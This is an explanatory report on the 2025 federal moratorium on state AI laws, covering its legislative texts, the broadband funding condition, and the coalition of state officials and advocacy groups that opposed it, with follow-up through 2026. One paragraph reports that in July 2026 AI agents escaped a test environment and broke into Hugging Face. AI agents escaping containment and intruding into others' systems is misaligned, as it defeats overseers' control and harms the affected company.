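# The opposition coalition against the 2025 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

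## The proposed moratorium and the case made for it

The moratorium on state AI laws was a provision in the US federal budget bill of 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1). In its first form it would have stopped every state, county and city from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so little would have replaced the state and local ones. State officials of both parties, advocacy organizations and populist Republicans opposed the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

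Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress usually preempts by replacing state rules with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without setting a national one, something Congress "has never really done before", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That is slightly too strong, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access without imposing a federal one. But that act covered one kind of tax, while the moratorium covered almost everything a state might want to require of an AI system.

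Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. A reconciliation bill, which is a budget bill under special rules, needs only a simple majority. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of such bills. Any senator may object to a provision, and the presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. Setting that ruling aside takes 60 votes, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains. The Byrd rule accounts for much of what changed between the House and Senate versions.

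### The House text of 22 May

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The moratorium was in a section that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). The phrase about interstate commerce was added after the committee version of 13 May, according to Tech Policy Press's tracker.

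Under the moratorium, states could have kept their existing AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced either until 2035.

The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that materially influences or replaces a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. Statistical modeling is much older than what most people mean by AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that states might no longer be able to oversee insurance algorithms and utility rate models. Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, addressed the Senate version, which kept the same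 definition.

Under the moratorium, states could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. They could also enforce requirements under generally applicable laws, meaning laws that treat AI like any other technology, if those requirements applied equally to non-AI systems doing a comparable job. For example, if a landlord screened tenants with software, a state could still punish discrimination under a housing law that applies equally to a human clerk, a spreadsheet and an AI model, but it could not enforce a law that specifically required bias audits of AI screening tools.

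That was probably the intent, and the law firm Kelley Drye read the provision this way in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*. But the House text joined its conditions with "and", so read literally, it exempted a law only if the law's main purpose was to facilitate AI *and* it treated AI like other technology. No fraud statute meets the first condition. A court would probably have held that a fraud statute does not regulate AI and so needs no exemption, but the wording gave opponents a real basis for objecting.

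A state that defied the House version would have been unable to enforce its law, because any company facing enforcement could have cited the federal statute in its defense. The state would not have lost any federal money.

### The Senate text of 5 June and the broadband money

A flat ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal funding to get it past the Byrd rule. His text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund created in 2021 that pays states to extend internet access to places without it. The text also allowed the program to pay for AI infrastructure and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding.

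The prohibition itself barely changed, as the full text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows, but the exemption for criminal penalties disappeared. The exemption for generally applicable laws became simpler and no longer included the House's requirement that the law treat comparable systems in the same manner.

A state that enforced an AI law now stood to lose broadband money, and the two senior senators on the committee disagreed about how much. Cruz held that only the new $500 million was at stake, so a state that did not want it could ignore the moratorium. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

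Cantwell replied that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk, citing two clauses. One barred the government from committing any money under "this section" to a state that was not in compliance, and "this section" meant the entire BEAD statute, not just the new appropriation. The other let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that runs BEAD, take back grants it had already awarded. She gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Utah had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would lay the cable, and before doing so it would have had to certify that it was not enforcing its AI law, even if it sought none of the new funding.

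Cantwell's reading of the June text was the stronger one. The words "this section" cover the whole program, and nothing in the 5 June draft limited the clawback to new money. The parliamentarian's actions also support her reading. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June, to general surprise, but reopened her decision five days later, and the committee rewrote the condition. In Obsolete's reading of the new wording, a state that accepted any of the new money also put its older grant at risk, while a state that refused it was safe. On 30 June Cantwell still maintained that all the money could be at stake and Cruz still denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

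Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but according to Obsolete, Montana's equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. The pressure to accept the bargain was therefore greatest on rural, mostly Republican states, which were also the least likely to have passed the kind of AI law that worried Cruz.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 29 June

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which guards performers against AI imitation of their voices. Axios (2025) reported that in late June she privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws. Their 29 June agreement was less generous to the states. It would have lasted five years and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business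 practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice. States could have enforced those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and lawyers immediately disputed the effect of that test.

The penalty for a state was now loss of access to the $500 million, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that companies would probably also be able to sue to block enforcement themselves. If so, any company that a state tried to regulate could have challenged its AI laws if the state had taken the money. The compromise never came to a separate vote. The official record, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), lists it as withdrawn on 1 July.

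### What supporters argued

The case for the moratorium began with the number of AI bills. In a letter to Senate leaders on 9 June, which chambers of commerce from more than forty states also signed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first months of 2025. Most bills fail, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. The number of state AI laws in force was nearer 100, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, an account sympathetic to the moratorium.

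Supporters called the result a patchwork of differing state laws that one company must obey at once. They objected partly to the legal fees, which the Chamber expected to fall hardest on small firms. It cited its own 2024 research, in which a quarter of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. The letter also argued that strict state laws would affect states that pass no AI laws. Software companies prefer to sell one product nationwide, so if they build it to satisfy the strictest state, customers everywhere get the version that state's legislature chose. The Cruz committee's summary said that a "single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for the country. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce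 for this reason.

This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on the inflated count. A voter in Ohio has no say in who sits in the California legislature. Obsolete replied that state AI laws differ without contradicting one another, so a company can obey them all. When its author asked for an example of two laws that no company could satisfy together, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, did not give one and said instead that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Still, working through 57 definitions costs money even if none of them conflict, and the point about the strictest state holds whether or not the laws conflict.

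Supporters argued that competition with China made the moratorium urgent. The Cruz committee's summary said that without action by Congress, America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" in AI. Thierer also linked state rules to American competitiveness, and House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the provision on national-security grounds. The evidence for this argument was thin. None of the three documents (the summary, the Chamber's letter and Thierer's article) estimated how much state laws had slowed any American developer, and China regulates its own AI companies more tightly than the United States does.

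The last argument was that a pause would give Congress time to study the technology and write one national law. Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, which appears to be where the idea started. He and Cruz also argued that the public would still be protected in the meantime, because fraud, civil-rights, product-recall and common law would still apply to AI. But no version of the text required Congress to write a national law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, had conceded the difficulty in February 2025, saying "We can't preempt something with nothing".

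Large technology companies mostly wanted federal law to override state AI laws, though not always through a moratorium. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for this in comments to the White House earlier in 2025, and OpenAI and Google had each wanted some kind of national framework to go with it. By June a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pressing for the moratorium, and American Edge, a group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a state patchwork would be "a real mess". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", since it would prevent states from acting with no national policy as a backstop.

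### Later federal attempts

After the defeat, Republican leaders tried in November 2025 to put similar language into the annual defense bill, as Keely Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress passed the bill without it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of their BEAD money. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that this applied only to laws on AI development.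 On 23 July Obernolte introduced a smaller bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft surfaced in September. As of that month, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). As of early December 2026 Congress has enacted no preemption of state AI laws. Democrats take over the House in January, and the FRONTIER Act is already under revision. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would let state laws stricter than the federal one stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

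## State attorneys general, legislators and governors

State officials had the most power to lose from the moratorium, and they objected early. Groups of state attorneys general, state legislators and Republican governors each sent Congress a letter between 16 May and 27 June 2025.

### The attorneys general

Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May, six days before the House vote. They represented 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Some news reports give other totals, but the letter has 40 signatures. According to the Washington State Attorney General, who also signed, the attorneys general of Colorado and Vermont, both Democrats, and of New Hampshire and Tennessee, both Republicans, led the letter. Of the 37 state attorneys general who signed, 22 were Democrats and 15 were Republicans. The 13 who did not sign, including those of Texas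 and Florida, were all Republicans.

The attorneys general mainly objected that the bill would remove state protections without replacing them. They called it "irresponsible" to halt everything the states were doing when Congress had not acted (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). They compared AI with privacy and social media, where states had stepped in after years of federal inaction. Rob Bonta of California, whose state is home to OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, added that states must be able to respond to "emerging and evolving AI technology".

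The attorneys general offered to work on a federal AI framework, provided that they could help enforce it. Some federal consumer laws already allow this. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, a state attorney general can sue a company in federal court for breaking the federal rules. An attorney general could therefore accept a national standard and still object to the moratorium, which contained no standard to enforce.

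Six Democratic attorneys general and California's privacy regulator answered the supporters' patchwork argument in a separate letter of 23 June, calling concerns about a patchwork "overstated" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). They cited privacy law, where nearly twenty states had followed California's 2018 privacy act with comprehensive acts that resembled one another because the states had worked together on them. They also noted that federal laws on medical and financial privacy set a minimum that states may exceed.

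Privacy is a favorable example, though, because states had several years to settle on similar laws. On AI, Colorado, Utah and Texas had each just taken a different approach.

### The 260 legislators

On 3 June, twelve days after the House vote, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter asking it to drop the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that organized the letter. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate, led the effort. The country has about 7,400 state legislators, so fewer than one in 25 signed. The letter is therefore stronger evidence of bipartisan opposition than of opposition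 by most legislators.

The legislators were partly defending laws they had already passed. They listed measures on consumer transparency, government technology purchases, patient protection and artists' rights (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). They were also defending their ability to respond to unforeseen problems. They argued that fifty legislatures could try different rules and learn from the results, and that state and local governments were "more nimble" than Congress and federal agencies.

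Supporters of the moratorium also thought states moved faster than Congress, but they considered this a danger. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that Congress had to solve the problem "before the states get too far ahead", according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

The legislators asked Congress only to reject any preemption of state and local AI laws in the 2025 reconciliation bill. They left open what they would accept in an ordinary federal AI law. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework.

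On 26 June eight Republican legislators argued against the moratorium again at an online press conference hosted by ARI. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Guffey warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after heavy use of an AI companion. If the moratorium passed, Guffey planned to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court".

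Heidi Balderree, a Utah state senator, called federal interference "a constitutional issue". A constitutional challenge to the moratorium would have had some basis but uncertain prospects. Hung (2026), in a law review article on the House text, examined the moratorium under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which forbids Congress to give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court applied that doctrine in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) when it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. But the Court also explained in *Murphy* that Congress may give private companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did when it deregulated the airlines. A court could have read the moratorium as giving AI companies such a right.

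The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that represents legislators and their staff, opposed both versions. In a May letter, NCSL (2025) argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" for a technology that was still changing. It counted about 550 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, roughly half the number the moratorium's supporters cited. On 24 June, NCSL's officers, led by the Utah Republican Wayne Harper, urged senators to reject the Senate text and objected to its broadband condition as coercive.

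### Sanders and the Republican governors

On 27 June seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Sanders had been a White House press secretary in Trump's first term. The other signatories governed six Southern states (Tennessee, Georgia, Alabama, South Carolina, Louisiana and Oklahoma), five Midwestern states (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska and the two Dakotas) and five Western states (Utah, Idaho, Montana, Wyoming and Alaska).

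The Republican governors took care not to oppose the president. They praised the bill's tax cuts, welfare changes and border measures, and they supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reported. They asked only that Congress remove the moratorium, which they described as a small portion of the bill.

Sanders had made most of the same points that week in a Washington Post article, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. She cited Arkansas laws that set copyright guidelines for generative AI, protected people from the use of their likeness without consent and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. She argued that the moratorium would stop such laws while states waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. She doubted that those would ever come, because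 Congress had moved so slowly to protect children from social media and the industry would lobby against any rules. She also argued that the founders had designed the federal system to let states act as "laboratories of democracy".

The governors agreed with the moratorium's supporters that the United States was competing with China over AI. But they said that states had also been tough on China, for instance by barring Chinese-affiliated companies from owning farmland, and that the country should not sacrifice its own people's safety to win. This response appealed to Republican priorities but did not address whether state laws slow American developers.

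The governors' letter and Sanders's article both described a flat ban like the House's and didn't mention that the Senate version was a condition on federal broadband money. On the day of the governors' letter, the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the moratorium could stay in the bill as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. For a state that could do without that money, the moratorium was a smaller threat than the governors suggested. The ruling also meant that opponents could no longer count on the Byrd rule to remove the moratorium, so they needed senators' votes. The governors had shown Republican senators how to oppose the moratorium while supporting Trump and the bill.

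Ten Republican governors did not sign the governors' letter: those of Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio, Texas, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. Their absence is weak evidence that they favored the moratorium. Texas legislators had just passed an AI law, and the attorneys general of seven of the ten states had signed the May letter. Only Florida, Kentucky, Texas and West Virginia had neither their governor nor their attorney general sign, and Kentucky's governor, a Democrat, was not eligible to sign the Republican letter.

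### Which state laws the House text would have blocked

All three groups wrote as if the moratorium would end almost every state protection against AI. The attorneys general gave examples that can be used to check this claim, including laws on sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms, AI disclosure and spam calls. Whether the moratorium would have blocked a law depends heavily on that law's wording. The analysis below assumes that each of the House's exemptions applied on its own, as the drafters probably intended, even though some were joined by "and".

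Most laws against sexual deepfakes would have survived. States generally make it a crime to create or share these images, and the House text let states enforce any provision with a criminal penalty. A victim's right to sue was less secure. A statute that covered every fabricated sexual image was probably safe because it treated AI like photo-editing software. If a statute covered only AI-generated images, a defendant could have cited the moratorium, although a court might have ruled that punishing someone for sharing a picture does not regulate an AI system.

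Sanders's claim that states would be "unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade" was therefore wrong about the House text. It had more basis in the Senate text, which dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. But even under the Senate text, a general law against child sexual abuse material would probably have applied, and a state could have enforced an AI-specific law if it gave up broadband money.

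The House text would have blocked most laws aimed at rent-setting algorithms, which analyze data on local rents and recommend prices to landlords. Such software counted as an automated decision system if its recommendations came from statistical modeling and materially influenced landlords' decisions. The moratorium also applied to cities, including San Francisco, which banned the software in 2024. States could still have used their antitrust laws, which forbid competing landlords to fix prices by any means. But they would have had to prove collusion in each case, which a specific ban does not require.

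Chatbot disclosure laws would have been the most vulnerable to the moratorium. Utah's disclosure law could not pass a test of equal treatment, because a human clerk has no duty to disclose being human. It also carries fines rather than criminal penalties. General consumer law would still have applied to a company that lied about its chatbot being an AI, but probably not to one that simply failed to disclose it.

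Spam-call laws were fairly safe from the moratorium because most of them restrict unwanted calls or recorded messages whatever technology a company uses. A machine that dials numbers and plays a recording also falls outside the definition of an automated decision system, since it makes no decision for anyone. A rule written only for AI-generated voices would have been at risk.

Supporters of the moratorium called such fears overstated, since general laws would still apply to AI. They were right about conduct that was already illegal, and the state officials seldom acknowledged this. But the argument fails for duties and rights that exist only in state laws about automated systems. These include Utah's disclosure rule and the right to opt out of automated processing that leads to decisions with legal effects. The California Privacy Protection Agency found this opt-out right in the privacy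 laws of more than a dozen states, including Tennessee and Texas.

Opponents also argued that the surviving laws would be hard to use. In a letter from advocacy organizations, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) warned that regulators would often find it "virtually impossible" to see enough of an AI system to enforce general laws on discrimination or injury. For example, a state needs to know how tenant-screening software scores applicants to show that it discriminates, and a law requiring bias audits would produce that information in advance. "Virtually impossible" is too strong, since a state that suspects discrimination can still demand records in an investigation or lawsuit. But the state would first need a reason for suspicion, which audits often supply.

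### How far the groups held together

The attorneys general and legislators wrote again when new proposals appeared. The table compares their letters. Its counts of Republican attorneys general exclude those from territories.

| Date | Signers | Republicans | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | 15 | Against the moratorium |
| November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | 11 | Against a moratorium in the defense bill |
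| September 2026 | 26 attorneys general | 1 | For federal AI regulation that leaves state laws in force |
| June 2025 | 260 legislators | 130 | Against the moratorium |
| June 2026 | 203 legislators | 98 | Against three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act |

The National Association of Attorneys General sent the November 2025 letter on behalf of the 36 attorneys general. They repeated the earlier arguments but put more weight on chatbots, warning of "delusional" outputs and of AI tools that had inappropriate conversations with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Five Republicans who had signed in May, from Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, did not sign this letter, while Idaho's attorney general joined. Trump had publicly backed a new attempt at preemption a week earlier, according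 to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). His support may have discouraged some Republicans from signing.

Colorado, which had helped lead the May letter, was missing for a different reason. Its Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote to Congress separately. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he opposed a broad moratorium but accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that state action risked creating "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and that Colorado's own AI law needed much improvement. He thought the best federal framework would preempt state authority "in most areas" and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. His main objection, then, was that the moratorium came without such standards.

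In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident led attorneys general to write to Congress again in September. Twenty-six of them, led by Letitia James of New York, asked it to regulate the industry immediately. They came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) gives 23 states in its headline but lists 24. The attorneys general wanted expert-led federal oversight of safety testing and government investigations of AI incidents. They also wanted a ban on preempting state laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Colorado signed, although Weiser had recommended broad preemption less than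 a year before.

Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican among them. The letter asked for much more than the earlier ones had, so the other Republicans' absence does not mean that they had come to favor preemption. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reported that, in August, 15 Republican attorneys general had sent OpenAI their own letter about the same incident. They demanded that the company preserve its records and halt some high-risk cybersecurity tests. Republican attorneys general were therefore still willing to confront an AI company, but nearly all did not join the call for federal regulation.

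The legislators remained balanced between the parties. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the June 2026 letter, again with ARI's help. Its 203 signers came from 42 states, and 51 of them had also signed in 2025. The opposition therefore did not depend on one fixed group, although four-fifths of the 2025 signers did not sign again.

The legislators found the draft too broad, even though it was much milder than the moratorium and came with a federal framework. According to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), they expected companies to use it in court against laws that the draft's sponsors had not meant to cover. They also feared it would threaten laws on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse images, and thought Congress should first create comprehensive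 protections of its own.

The governors have since taken a more conciliatory line through a different body. In October 2026 Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, formed a bipartisan group on AI, citing federal inaction, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. The group published its principles on 22 November in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The group's other leaders are Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and the Republicans Spencer Cox of Utah and Mike Braun of Indiana. Of the two Republicans, only Cox had signed Sanders's letter.

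The governors proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states govern how people and organizations use AI. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models. Their proposed division of authority resembles the one in the draft that the 203 legislators rejected, which would have barred state laws on developing models but left states free to regulate their use. It is also hard to reconcile with the attorneys general's September letter, which defended laws in California, New York and Illinois that apply to developers.

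The governors did not endorse preemption, however. In *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, an article critical of the governors, Charles (2026) reports that they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and will judge any attempt to do so by the association's existing principles of federalism. State officials who agreed in 2025 that Congress should not block their laws without replacing them now disagree about which laws they would give up for a federal standard.

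## Child-safety, civil-rights and AI-safety organizations

State officials opposed the moratorium partly to keep their own powers. Advocacy organizations, which had no such powers, worried about losing particular laws, mostly ones that helped tenants, workers, children or musicians. They wrote to Congress in large coalitions with overlapping memberships.

### Civil-rights groups

On 12 June senators received a letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which has over 240 member organizations. Fifty-nine other groups signed the letter, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Their main concern was algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, disability or another protected trait. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* cited screening tools that had advised landlords to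 reject qualified Black and Latino renters, and systems that had cut disabled people off from public benefits. The ACLU later named hiring and credit as well, in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

The groups stood to lose newer laws that make discrimination easier to prevent or detect, though discrimination itself would have stayed illegal under general civil-rights law. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to assess high-risk systems for discrimination, and an Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would evaluate their video interviews. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a report for ARI, the group behind the state legislators' letter, rated sixteen state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. It rated only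 six as "likely", including the Colorado and Illinois laws.

Some of the civil-rights groups' other claims were weaker. They warned that the moratorium could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws", but Senator Cantwell, who also opposed it, thought it would block only those laws' AI provisions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The groups also said that a broad reading of the moratorium could block state laws requiring tests of facial recognition, and noted that six of the seven people the technology was known to have misidentified were Black. But Haykel expected two state laws on government use of AI to survive because they did not appear to regulate interstate commerce, and rated Maine's limits on facial surveillance as only "possibly" at risk.

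The letter asked senators to remove the moratorium altogether because it "cannot be saved through edits". On 30 June the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) added that senators should vote no on the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and that it would score any such vote, counting it in its record of how senators act on civil rights. It also promised to score the strike amendment in *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*. The compromise never came to a vote, so only the second promise had any effect. Such scores probably matter most to Democrats, who needed little persuading to oppose the moratorium.

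### Consumer groups and unions

On 25 June Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent senators *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter signed by 143 organizations (the list has 144 entries, but National Nurses United appears twice). The signatories included consumer groups such as Public Citizen, unions of teachers, musicians and service workers, several environmental groups and the software organization Mozilla. They wrote that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" and called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail".

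They also answered the claim that state laws slow innovation, arguing that people adopt a new technology when they trust it and that holding companies responsible for harm builds that trust. They cited the automobile as a precedent but gave no evidence about AI.

The signatories claimed that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This was overstated, because general laws on fraud and negligence would probably still have applied. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, went further and said the moratorium would block lawsuits over wrongful death and medical mistakes whenever AI was involved.

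Unions had a better case on automation. The dockworkers' union warned that the moratorium would stop states from passing laws to protect workers from AI in ports, warehouses and hospitals. It would probably have blocked many such laws, such as a requirement that self-driving trucks carry a human driver, which no general law would have imposed.

### Child-safety groups

Child-safety groups wrote to Congress three times. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, led the first letter, from 77 organizations, on 21 May with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance (Common Sense Media, 2025). A second letter followed on 27 June. The third, on 30 June, attacked the compromise that Blackburn and Cruz had reached the night before. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI led it, and more than 130 organizations signed it. More than 60,000 people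 also petitioned the Senate, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*.

The groups were most worried about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Some of these chatbots had held sexual conversations with children or encouraged them to harm themselves. The groups also wanted states to be able to act against fake nude images and social media feeds that show children videos about eating disorders. In the 27 June letter, they reported that 15 percent of high school students knew of a classmate targeted with AI-generated sexual images. They thought lawmakers had waited too long to regulate social media and were about to repeat the mistake with AI.

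The 30 June letter had an unusually wide range of signatories. They included the NAACP, Greenpeace, the American Federation of Teachers and several organizations founded by bereaved parents, as well as two conservative groups: the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian group that campaigns against abortion, and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage. Neither conservative group had signed the Demand Progress letter or the Leadership Conference letter, which were about discrimination and corporate accountability as much as children.

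### The "undue or disproportionate burden" test

The third child-safety letter relied on a legal argument that Arnold and Bullock had published on the evening of 29 June. The compromise exempted several kinds of law, including those on child online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, on the condition that they address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

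It was unclear whether this condition applied to every example in the list or only to the last, common law, which judges develop case by case. Arnold and Bullock thought it applied to the whole list, partly because a comma separated the condition from the items before it. They also pointed out that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI more than it burdens anything else, so a condition for common law alone would have had little purpose. The end of the clause also supports their reading, because it refers to the purposes of "the law or regulation", which fits the statutes in the list better than common law.

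If the condition covered the whole list, laws written for AI were at risk of being blocked. Legislators pass such laws because AI has created a new problem, so the cost of complying falls mainly on AI companies. The 130 organizations wrote that these laws "burden AI systems by design", and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same point. New York's 2024 law against addictive feeds, for example, is plainly a child-safety law, but it mainly restricts recommendation algorithms, which probably count as automated decision systems. A social media company could therefore have argued that the burden was disproportionate.

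The argument depends on what the burden is compared with. If a court had compared it with the burden on other technologies, almost any law aimed at AI would have failed. But a court could have compared it with what the law was trying to achieve, because the clause allowed states to "reasonably effectuate" a law's purposes. A law against voice cloning can hardly work without restricting cloning software, so it might well have survived on this reading. The child-safety letter did not address this reading, and Arnold and Bullock conceded only that other readings might exist.

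Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to protect, shows how hard the test would have been to apply. Tennessee already let people sue over unauthorized commercial use of their name, photograph or likeness. The 2024 act updated that law and made Tennessee the first state to protect performers against AI impersonation, according to PYMNTS. It added protection for a person's voice, including simulations of it. An advertiser can break this rule by hiring a human impersonator or by using an AI clone, so Tennessee could have argued that the rule treated AI like anything else. But the act also made companies liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to reproduce people's voices or likenesses without permission, and that burden falls almost entirely on AI companies.

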